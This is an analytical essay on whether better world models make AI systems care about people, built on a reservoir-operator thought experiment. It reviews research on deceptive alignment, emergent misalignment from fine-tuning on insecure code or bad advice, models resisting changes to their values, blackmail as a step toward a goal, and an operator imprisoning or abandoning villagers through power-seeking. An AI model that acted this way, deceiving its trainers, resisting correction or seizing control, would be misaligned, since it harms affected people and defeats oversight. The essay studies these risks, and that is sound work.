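Because the formula multiplies its terms, a regulator with no influence or no knowledge is completely ineffective, however well it does on the rest. Ethics enters the formula only by subtracting the actions that the rules forbid. Suppose the operator has ten release schedules and three of them would leave the village dry. An ethical rule against those three leaves seven, so by the formula the operator is 30 per cent less effective than a rival that would use all ten. Ashby concludes that an unethical regulator has the advantage in a contest for control, and that people who do not specify an ethical system will get an unethical one.

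The formula supports the first half of his case better than the second. It shows that truth, prediction and intelligence can all be high in a regulator with no ethical rules. But the significance of the 30 per cent depends on how it was counted. If the operator would never have chosen the three forbidden schedules, losing them makes no difference to it, and if the villagers trust the operator and let it control more gates, its rules may increase its influence. The claim that people will get an unethical regulator unless they ask for an ethical one is a prediction about what designers and training produce. It does not follow from the fact that a regulator can work without ethics.

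The same objection applies to much of the case for separation. No trained system consists only of reason, which Hume argued moves nobody by itself. Training a network changes how it acts as well as what it can predict, often by adjusting the same connections. A large language model has no single sign that a designer could reverse, as there is in a chess program. To find out whether a particular network would open the gates, an engineer would have to study that network and its training.

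## The view that a world model supplies concepts and training attaches the caring

Some AI researchers accept that a mind can know about something without caring about it, but still expect good prediction to provide much of what caring requires. On their view, a network that predicts human affairs well will learn concepts such as harm and consent. Having these concepts does not make the network care about them, just as knowing what a paperclip is does not make anyone want paperclips. But it makes later training easier, because that training only has to make the network act on a concept it already has.

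The reservoir's operator might need both concepts for its forecasts. To predict which villagers will fall ill, it has to track how a dry cistern affects different people. To predict who will sabotage the gates, it may have to distinguish villagers who agreed to a smaller ration from those who had one forced on them. It could use this knowledge to protect the village or to break its resistance, depending on what the later training rewards.

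### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), which is about making AI systems pursue what people want, develops a version of this view. Wentworth begins with a model so detailed that it needs no concepts, a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so it would contain their values in the same way that their bodies do. But an engineer trying to build a machine that serves those values could not find them among the molecules without knowing which patterns to look for. Wentworth concludes that predictive power alone is not enough to pick out human values.

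A molecular simulation of a forest contains no simple sign that a tree is present, but some neural networks that learn by prediction do contain one, such as a single neuron that responds to trees. Networks with different designs and training data develop such signs, so something they have in common probably explains it.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. Nearly all the details of a tree, such as the positions of its molecules and the exact pattern of its bark, make no predictable difference to anything far away, because random disturbances in between drown them out. A few facts, such as its species, do carry information about distant things, including other trees. A network cannot pass every detail along, so it keeps a summary. If $x$ is the full state of some part of the world, $Y$ is anything far away and $f(x)$ is the summary, a good summary satisfies:

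$$P(Y \mid x) \approx P(Y \mid f(x))$$

For the reservoir, $x$ could be the position of every water molecule in the lake, and $f(x)$ the lake's level and temperature. Someone who knows the level can forecast next week's flow past the village about as well as someone who knows where all the molecules are. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world largely determines which summaries work, and many different learners will therefore arrive at the same ones.

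Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Evolution assembled human values from whatever impulses happened to help people's ancestors reproduce, so they might seem too haphazard to form a natural category. Wentworth replies that trees are just as haphazard inside and still form one. He put the chance at about 70 per cent that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent human values in some simple way.

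He has since narrowed the claim. He is confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, because people care about things like other people, trees and cars rather than arbitrary collections of atoms. He is much less sure about the values themselves, which vary far more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. Under the narrower claim, the operator would have the concepts of villagers, thirst and water, but those concepts would not determine how to weigh the villagers' thirst against the farmer's contract. This is much weaker than davidad's claim that models have grasped *good* itself.

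Even if the narrower claim is true, training could attach the caring to a concept that is close to the intended one but not the same. A learner keeps the concepts it has a use for, and several may roughly match the one people have in mind. The operator might class the villagers as beings who suffer without water, as people likely to complain, and as people the law protects. These classes mostly overlap, but a bedridden man who lives alone can suffer without being able to complain. If later training attached the operator's concern to people likely to complain, the operator would look after most of the village but neglect him.

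### Attaching a goal to a concept

Concepts learned for prediction might make the later training easier by reducing the number of labels it needs. Suppose the operator's overseers label possible releases of water as acceptable or unacceptable. Each label supplies at most one bit of information. If the operator had only raw gauge readings, the rule behind the labels might take thousands of bits to specify, and so at least that many labels to learn. But if it already had about a thousand candidate concepts, including "harm to the villagers", ten well-chosen labels could be enough to pick that one out, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

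The labels record what the overseers noticed and believed, which is not always what harms the villagers. Wentworth assumes that any data about what people want will be a proxy, or measurable stand-in. A learner with plenty of clean data would score best by modelling how the overseers produce their labels, including their mistakes.

Wentworth's hope depends on the labels being noisy enough that the learner may be unable to work out exactly how the overseers produce them. The concept of what people value, which the learner already has from predicting people, might then fit the labels about as well as anything else, and training might settle on it. The data would have to be good enough to lead the learner to that concept but too poor to reveal the labelling process, and Wentworth admits that such data may not exist. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance if the learner has the concept.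 With a 70 per cent chance that it does, the whole route is about 10 per cent likely (0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 0.1). The failure he most expected was a system that only seems to do what people want, because people who try one training target after another will keep whichever systems seem to work.

On this view, better prediction could do harm as well as good. A learner that understands people better has a more accurate concept of what they value, but it can also better predict which labels its overseers will give. If training rewards agreement with those labels, it may favour the learner's model of the overseers over its concept of what people value.

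### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that it is hard to direct a machine at what people value, rather than at a proxy, because values mostly concern things nobody observes directly. A person may want strangers she will never meet to be happy, not just to look happy. Suppose an AI tries to learn what she wants by showing her pictures from several possible worlds and asking her to rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is under way in a remote country. If none of the pictures shows it, she will rank that world as high as the others. If a news photograph shows mass graves, she will rank the world low, but the AI may learn only that she wants genocides kept out of the news.

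Let $X$ be the real state of the world, $O$ what she sees of it, and $u(X)$ how much she values that state. Her rankings can reflect only her estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid O]$$

If training rewards a machine for raising this estimate, the machine can do so either by improving the world or by arranging what she sees. Suppose the overseers judge the reservoir's operator by weekly photographs of the village square. The operator could fill every cistern in the village, or it could use less water by filling only the one in the square.

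Asking people to judge the machine's actions instead of pictures helps less than one might expect, because people cannot foresee all the effects of a complicated plan, and some actions would not fit their understanding of the world. For example, nobody a thousand years ago could have given a useful opinion on genetic engineering.

Some values also refer to things that may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Suppose the villagers care most about the contentment of a river spirit. An operator that adopted their model of the river would forecast badly, but one that used its own model might find nothing in it that matches what they want. Such mismatches could become more common as a machine's model improves and moves away from people's. Thirst is less likely to cause a mismatch, because any careful observer of people would notice it.

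### Easier to specify, but likelier?

Alignment researchers have argued on internet forums about how much a better world model helps. One side holds that any good goal has to refer to things in the agent's world model, so goals can improve as the model gets better at handling new situations. An agent also has to revise its goals when its concepts change. If the operator began to track separate households instead of treating the village as a single withdrawal of water, it would have to restate any goal about the village in terms of households.

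Critics agree that a better world model makes it possible, in principle, to specify a goal closer to what people value. They deny that this makes a good outcome likely, because engineers would still have to find the right concept in a network they hardly understand and aim the system at it before the system became dangerous. Defenders concede that someone has to supply a reliable procedure for locating the target concept, which they regard as the core of the alignment problem. They are more hopeful than the critics partly because they think researchers can learn from how the human brain does it.

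So neither side thinks that improving a world model produces care by itself. Some researchers hope to add the care themselves by learning to read a network's world model, finding the concept they want, and building another agent to pursue it. *Alignment By Default* discusses a similar plan but warns that nobody knows what kind of thing a value would be inside a network, so people might look at one and not recognise it.

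The step can also fail in a way that is hard to detect. A system that learns what its trainers want before its own aims have settled may come to do what they want as a means to something else, such as avoiding correction. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Such an operator might keep the cisterns full only while it needed the trainers' approval.

### Learning values along with knowledge

Language models may not need a separate step to make them care, because they learn values from the same texts that teach them about the world. Heylighen (2026) argues this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* and therefore exempts language models from the orthogonality thesis.

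His argument starts from the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine everything that might be relevant to a decision. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{2000}$ possible 500-word answers, so a model could never score them all against a goal. Animals cope because their evolved values direct their attention to what matters to them, such as food and danger. Language models, he says, cope by predicting which continuation is plausible. Since writers mostly write what their readers find acceptable, plausible continuations are mostly decent ones. A model will very probably complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation. Asked to maximise paperclip production, it will plan a factory but will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that step plausible.

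A capable mind does seem to need something to direct its attention, but this need not be kindness. An operator that wanted to drive the villagers out would also ignore the birds on the lake and concentrate on the cisterns. The frame problem may show that intelligence needs some values, but it does not show which ones.

The argument about texts is more promising, but people also write crime novels, propaganda and threats, and a model that predicts a murderer's monologue well has to continue it in character. A model learns from human writing as a whole which values go with which kind of writer, so its answers will be decent only while it writes as a decent person would.

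One of Heylighen's own examples also suggests that plausibility is not a reliable safeguard. He describes an AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for evidence to blackmail the user's boss with. He thinks guardrails can prevent this, and mentions strengthening them through training with human feedback and the "constitution" of ethical rules that Anthropic gives its models. But blackmail, like using people as raw material for paperclips, would be an intermediate step towards a goal the user had set. If some unethical steps are plausible enough to need guardrails, learning from human text has not ruled them out.

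He does distinguish reproducing values from having them. He says living things have inherent values because they must constantly maintain themselves or die, while a language model has nothing at stake and takes its goals from its users, so it has only "acquired preferences". He finds this reassuring, because a model without drives will not want to dominate anyone. But by the same reasoning, it will not care about the villagers for their own sake. So even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that a good predictor of human writing will usually give humane answers.

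A critic could reject his biological requirement. If a system protected the villagers in new situations, even when this hindered its other aims, and kept doing so when its instructions or assigned role changed, it would be odd to deny that it cared about them just because it had no metabolism. Experiments can at least show how stable a language model's values are.

### Do a model's preferences fit together?

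Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models merely repeat scattered opinions or have preferences that fit together. They took 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders, so that a model that simply favoured the first option would come out as indifferent. Then they looked for scores that would explain the choices, using this formula for the probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$:

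$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

Here $m_x$ is the average value the model assigns to $x$, and the variance $v_x$ measures how much that value fluctuates. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns $d$ into a probability. If one outcome has an average value of 1, another has an average value of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time.

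Such scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately in test comparisons. Larger models also had circular preferences less often. The largest preferred $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and then $z$ to $x$ in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with these two features coherent. The absence of circular preferences shows only consistency, but the accurate predictions come closer to coherence in the stronger sense, because they mean that some of a model's preferences can be inferred from others. A simple function of the network's internal activity could also predict the scores. Li and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence before crediting a network with a model of something.

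In 20 two-step scenarios, larger models also tended to value a first step according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so these models were stating something like instrumental preferences, based on what they had learned about which events lead to which.

Some of the preferences were objectionable. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked outright, it might deny preferring one country's people to another's. They calculated these exchange rates by fitting a curve to the value the model placed on $N$ units of each good $X$:

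$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The method can exaggerate small preferences. If two countries have the same slope $a$, one life in country 2 counts as much as $e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$ lives in country 1. With a slope of 1, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3 between $b_2$ and $b_1$, but with a slope of 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough. A model that hardly responds to numbers can therefore appear to value one life at ten times another because of a slight preference between countries. An operator that rationed water would do harm through either bias or indifference to numbers, but its engineers would have to correct each problem differently.

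As the preferences became more consistent, the results were mixed. Larger models gave lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gains power through physical force, which is reassuring. But they were also more opposed to changes in their own values, which could make any bad values harder to correct. This is some evidence against the hope that a mind will lose its bad values as its values become more consistent.

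None of these choices required the models to give anything up, and a model that had just become better at imitating one kind of writer would choose consistently too. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60 per cent of the time. That shows some stability across ways of asking, but not that the models would act on their answers. All 23 models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may have different preferences.

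### Training on insecure code

Researchers can test more directly whether values are linked inside a model by changing one part of its behaviour and seeing what else changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is the emergent misalignment that davidad cites as a sign that models generalise moral concepts.

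Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. When they trained GPT-4o on secure answers to the same requests, it did not become misaligned, so neither the requests nor the extra coding practice explains the change. They then generated good and bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

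They tested the copies with 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, and the matching good advice did not. One copy had learned only to give bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

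The model may have copied traces of a malicious writer from the bad answers. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this possibility with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. They rewarded versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and these models also became broadly misaligned. A single score carries very little information, so the researchers concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This fits the arithmetic of the ten labels, except that here a small amount of feedback attached the model to something harmful.

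The experiments partly support Heylighen. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before they fine-tuned it on bad advice, it scored 7 per cent on their measure of misalignment. That score came from a few specific faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model was not generally malicious. Learning from text and being trained to help therefore seem to produce mostly decent answers. But fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned this version about as much as the standard one. A few thousand examples of bad car advice overrode much of what the model had learned from an enormous body of human writing.

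Conduct does not always spread this far. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned on the main test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), that misalignment spreads unevenly across test questions. A model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer them afterwards, so some of the relevant links probably existed already. The researchers also varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

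### Characters inside the network

Wang and colleagues think the misalignment spreads through personas. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. When fine-tuning rewards bad code or bad advice, the model can easily produce them by making a malicious character more active. Such characters also do other bad things, so the model begins to do those too. A "bad boy persona" or something similar appeared in the written reasoning of some of the misaligned models.

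To test the idea, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They then altered the network's activity $h$ by adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a feature's direction $v$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

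Ten features stood out. Adding the strongest one to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed the misalignment. This feature responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors.

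These details weaken davidad's reading of emergent misalignment. The features look more like characters and tones of voice than a single concept of evil. A model could connect reckless medical advice with bank robbery because the same sort of character recommends both, without representing what makes both wrong.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared mechanisms in a much smaller model, with about three billion parameters. They fine-tuned three copies, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations for extreme sports. On 168 questions outside these fields, between 27 and 35 per cent of each copy's answers were misaligned. The researchers then ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by how strongly each pushed the network's activity in the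 direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies.

They next replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model's heads. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical copy, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the finance copy, and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports copy. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers made much less difference. However, the researchers measured these reductions on only nine questions. All three copies also began as the same model, so their shared parts are less surprising than if they had learned separately.

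In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the malicious characters by searching a million web documents for text connected with the features that cause misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably misalign models, but fine-tuning on synthetic pairs of instructions and responses with the same content did.

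This result fits the middle view well. The documents teach a model what villains are like, while the pairs train it to respond as a villain would. More reading about harm affected conduct less reliably than practice in giving harmful responses. However, the documents were written by people and the pairs were synthetic, so the difference in format may not fully explain the result.

### Nudges in both directions

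The same links can also spread good conduct. Wang and colleagues retrained a copy of GPT-4o on secure code after insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps of four examples each, only one ambiguous case of misalignment remained. Accurate health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, worked nearly as well and lowered the rate to 0.5 per cent. Vetter and colleagues adjusted single features to make aligned models misaligned, at rates of up to 62 per cent, and to bring misaligned models almost back to normal.

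The recovery was partial. Training on good health advice suppressed the general malice, but that copy was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o to be helpful before anyone trained it to write insecure code, so it had earlier good conduct to return to. The experiment therefore does not show that a little good advice would make a model humane without that earlier training.

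Bad training examples can affect a model before the effect is noticeable in its answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5 per cent bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

Mazeika and colleagues tried a more deliberate correction. They trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. Whether the training improved the model's preferences depends on how good the assembly's preferences were.

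A few dozen steps of training on secure code can hardly have taught GPT-4o much about what hurts people. Its misaligned copies very probably had the information they needed to recognise bank robbery as harmful even while they were recommending it. The same could happen with the reservoir's operator. If engineers rewarded it for hiding faults in one gauge, it might begin to neglect the village as well. If they then rewarded accurate reports, it might start to look after the village again, with much the same model of the river throughout.

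## How caring about one thing spreads to what it depends on

An agent that already cares about something will, without extra training, start looking after whatever that thing depends on once it discovers the dependence and plans around it. This is the only way that better prediction reliably widens concern, and it works even if the agent never regards others' welfare as part of its own. People who think that knowing and caring are separate can accept this, because the agent's final goals stay the same. But the new care is instrumental, so it lasts only as long as the dependence does.

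### What a release of water is worth

Suppose an operator values only electricity, and filling the village's cisterns for a season would leave it with 5 fewer units. If its model contains nothing else about the village, it keeps the gates shut.

Then the operator learns that the crew that maintains its turbines lives in the village and will stay if there is water. If the cisterns run dry, there is a 30 per cent chance that the crew will leave, which would be a loss of 40 units for the operator. A release therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12 and is worth −5 + 12 = 7, so the operator opens the gates.

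Later the operator acquires machines that can do most of the crew's work. Losing the crew would now mean a loss of only 10 units, so a release prevents an expected loss of 3 and has a net value of −2. The operator shuts the gates again. It still knows that the villagers will go thirsty, and it may forecast their thirst more accurately than before.

Now suppose the operator cares intrinsically about the villagers, and counts each unit of their welfare as *w* units of electricity. Without the release, the villagers are certain to lose 20 units of welfare, so the release is worth −2 + 20*w* to the operator, which is positive if *w* is more than 0.1.

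| Operator's situation | Value of a release |
|---|---|
| It knows only the cost of the water | −5 |
| It knows that the crew may leave | −5 + 0.3 × 40 = +7 |
| Machines do most of the crew's work | −5 + 0.3 × 10 = −2 |
| Machines do most of the work, and it cares about the villagers | −2 + 20*w* |

Knowledge can reduce this kind of concern as well as increase it. If more years of records showed that the crew had only a 10 per cent chance of leaving, a release would be worth −5 + 4 = −1, even without any machines. Better prediction widens an agent's concern only if the agent had underestimated how much it depended on something.

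With a better model, the operator may also find a cheaper way to keep the crew. If a pipe to the crew's houses would do so at a cost of 1 unit, it would be worth 11, and the operator would prefer it to a release for the whole village, leaving the other households dry. If the crew's households bear 4 of the 20 units of loss, the pipe is worth 11 + 4*w* and the full release 7 + 20*w*, so the operator will supply everyone only if *w* is more than 0.25.

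### From ends to means

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, states a rule for how reasons pass from ends to means. Someone who has reason to do something, and no stronger reason against it, has reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make it possible, but only one. For example, someone with reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today has reason to buy a plane ticket. If a strike has grounded the planes, he still has reason to visit her but none to buy the ticket. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the everyday example that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate when they know the store has run out.

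The words "any one" weaken the case for keeping the crew. Raz imagines someone choosing between two equally good films, who has reason to buy a ticket for either. Once he has a ticket for one, he has a better reason to see that film and no longer has any reason to buy a ticket for the other. The crew and the machines are likewise two ways to keep the turbines running, so once the operator has paid for the machines, it has less reason to keep the crew, however well the crew has worked.

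Concern can pass along a chain of means, though it usually weakens at each link. Keeping the crew is worth 40 to the operator. If closing the village school would make the crew leave with probability 0.2, keeping the school open is worth 8. If the teacher's illness would close the school with probability 0.25, curing her is worth 2. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns against adding up such figures, because they may count the same value more than once. Here, the crew, the school and the teacher all matter to the operator for the sake of the same electricity.

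Raz writes about what people have reason to do, not what moves them. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and feeds her two-year-old only to stop his crying from disturbing her or to avoid prosecution. Raz thinks she has reason to feed him anyway, and therefore reason to buy food. But if the child were quiet and there were no law against neglect, she would let him go hungry, much as the operator lets the village go dry once it has its machines.

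### Which dependencies give an agent an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general rule for when an agent can have an instrumental reason to influence something. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It includes the agent's decision and its utility, which is whatever the agent is trying to maximise. An incentive to influence a variable $X$ is possible if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility:

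$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow X \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \text{utility}$$

In the operator's first model, one arrow runs from the gates to electricity. Another path runs from the gates to the cisterns and on to the villagers' thirst, where it ends. The operator therefore has no incentive to increase or reduce their thirst. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar condition for intention, in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving the agent's utility. By that standard, the villagers' thirst is an unintended side effect of the operator's plan for producing electricity.

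The better model adds an arrow from the cisterns to the crew's staying and another from the crew's staying to electricity, which completes the path. The path already existed in the real valley, but the operator could not plan around it without knowing about it.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether there is one depends on the numbers, and Everitt and colleagues define it by comparing two expected utilities:

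$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

The right side is the utility the agent expects from its best policy. The left side is the utility it would expect if $X$ took the value that some decision $d$ would give it, while everything else stayed as it was. If the two differ, being able to influence $X$ separately would matter to the agent. With the machines installed, the operator's best policy is to keep the gates shut, but full cisterns would still be worth 3 to it if filling them used no water. So it still has an incentive to fill them, and leaves them empty only because filling them uses water worth 5 to it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot be used to compare the strengths of different incentives, and whether the village gets water depends on those strengths.

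Intrinsic care adds an arrow from the villagers' welfare directly to the operator's utility. Machines cannot remove that arrow by doing the crew's work.

The rule also covers incentives to do harm, because a system can influence something without protecting it. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns reward when users click on them. Its choice of posts affects users' opinions, which affect their clicks. The system might earn more reward by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, since emotional users may be easier to predict.

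Their remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts. Changing the user's opinions then no longer improves the score, so the system has no incentive to manipulate them. It also has no incentive to protect them, because both incentives depend on the user's opinions affecting the score. The operator's engineers would face a similar choice about the crew. If they made the operator's score independent of the crew, the operator would lose its motive to supply water as well as its motive to hold on to the crew by unpleasant means.

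### Controlling or replacing what one depends on

The operator could keep its crew by barring the road out of the village. If guards cost less than 5 units a season and the crew worked just as well under guard, this would be cheaper than supplying water. The knowledge that made the operator value the crew would then lead it to imprison them.

The operator could also make itself less dependent. Without machines, its best option is to supply the village, which costs 5. With machines, it can shut the gates and accept an expected loss of 3. It therefore gains from any machines that cost less than 2 a season, but only because it no longer has to supply the village. The villagers lose 20 so that the operator can save at most 2. If *w* were above 0.1, the operator would keep supplying the village even with machines, so it would not have this motive to get them.

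Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-improvement, self-preservation, preserving one's goals and acquiring resources as such means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that many if not all of the proposed examples are forms of power-seeking. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, argues that an AI with a strange mixture of goals would probably want to build factories and other infrastructure, because they are likely to help with at least one of those goals. An AI that built its own infrastructure would have less need of the people who had built things for it.

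*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the thesis. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. For example, if a goal gives each outcome a random score between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome will score 1/2 on average, while one that can choose between two will average 2/3. The paper shows that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, most goals make it optimal for the agent to keep running and keep its options open. The theorem is about optimal behaviour, and the paper leaves the behaviour that real systems learn to later work.

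*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that can take resources from one region and use them in another. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and resources from there would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan exploits that region. The same is true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's condition could matter to it.

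The village's condition can matter to the operator by at most 20*w* units, which is 3 units if *w* is 0.15. With machines in place, keeping the water gains the operator only 5 − 3 = 2 units, which is less than the village's condition matters to it, so it supplies the village. If a new turbine gets 8 units of electricity from the same water, keeping the water gains 8 − 3 = 5 units, so the operator shuts the gates, even though it cares about the villagers as much as before. It would now supply the village only if *w* were above 0.25. As an agent finds better uses for what other people need, a small amount of intrinsic care may no longer be enough to protect them.

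Even an agent that cares about a region may not leave it as its inhabitants want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe of zeros and ones, in which the agent can burn digits for energy and use that energy to turn zeros into ones. It burns almost everything in a region it is indifferent to. In a region where it values ones, it turns nearly every digit into a one or burns it, so the inhabitants do well only if they wanted ones.

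Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that such arguments often conflate three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first claim does not imply the second, still less the third. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

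This is a good objection to the idea that every capable agent will seize whatever it can use. But Thorstad holds the values that stop him from robbing the bank for their own sake. They correspond to *w* in the reservoir, and an operator with no such values would have no reason to reject an easy way of holding the crew. Thorstad also gives a reason to expect language models to have some scruples. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it said no, citing the suffering this would cause. Its answer shows that it understood the moral objection, but is much weaker evidence of what it would do if it had the means.

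### Reasons to keep cooperating

Some writers think that intelligent agents will treat others well only because doing so serves their own goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Waser, who argued that cooperation and trade are useful for nearly any goal, and Hall, who expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically in order to gain from trade. The reservoir calculation may understate the case for this view because it covers a single season, and an operator that plans further ahead has more to lose.

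Suppose that the villagers' help is worth 1 unit a season to the operator after it has paid for their water, and that they will stop helping for good after one dry season. If the operator shuts the gates once, it saves 5 units now and loses 1 in every later season. Let δ be how much a unit next season counts compared with a unit now, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends first. Cooperation pays as long as:

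$$5 \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \times 1$$

This holds when δ is at least 5/6. A patient operator that expects to deal with the villagers for a long time will keep them supplied, even though it could gain by cheating them once. The villagers can be weaker than the operator, but they must have something to offer it and be able to withhold it.

The operator may also be unsure whether it will need them again. John Wentworth and David Lorell develop this idea in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025). Someone who wanted only to bake one cake would not mind if the oven melted afterwards. A chef who wants a restaurant to succeed for years does not know what tomorrow's customers will order, so while baking the cake he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that he or his colleagues might need, and puts things back where the others can find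 them.

The same caution can change the operator's decision. With machines installed, a release is worth −2. But suppose there is a one in ten chance of a breakdown that only the old crew could repair, and that the operator would lose another 100 if it faced the breakdown without them. The release removes the 30 per cent chance that the crew leaves, so it avoids a further expected loss of 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3 and is worth +1 overall. The operator would then look after the crew even though it probably won't need them.

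But better prediction can undermine this reason. If tests showed only a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a breakdown, the extra saving would fall to 0.3 and the release would be worth −1.7. Repeated cooperation has a similar weakness. An operator that can predict the last season in which it will need the villagers has nothing to lose by cheating them in that season, and if the villagers can predict it too, they have less reason to help in earlier seasons. Some of this caution will survive because no agent can predict everything, but an agent becomes less cautious as it becomes more certain that it can do without someone.

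Wentworth and Lorell concede that their chef might be quite willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope an AI could avoid this by not interfering with anything that is useful for many goals, whoever is pursuing those goals. In the restaurant, that would mean leaving clean plates and counter space for others. But the chef leaves plates for his colleagues because their success helps the restaurant he cares about. The operator and the villagers want the same water for different purposes, so the operator needs another reason to leave it for them.

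### When one side is much stronger

A large difference in power weakens both replies. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) identifies two sources of human leverage over an AI: its dependence on what people supply and the harm they can do to it if bargaining fails. The villagers have both at first, since they can withhold their labour or sabotage the gates. The machines remove most of the operator's need for their labour, and good locks and guards could prevent sabotage. If cooperation with the villagers is then worth nothing to the operator, even the most patient operator will gain nothing by continuing it.

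The same paper points out that the weaker side may end up worse off without an agreement than if the two sides had never met. Before anyone built the dam, the river ran past the village. If the villagers and the operator fail to agree, the villagers do not get that river back, because the operator controls it. They may therefore accept very bad terms, and the operator may still honour them only while it has something to gain.

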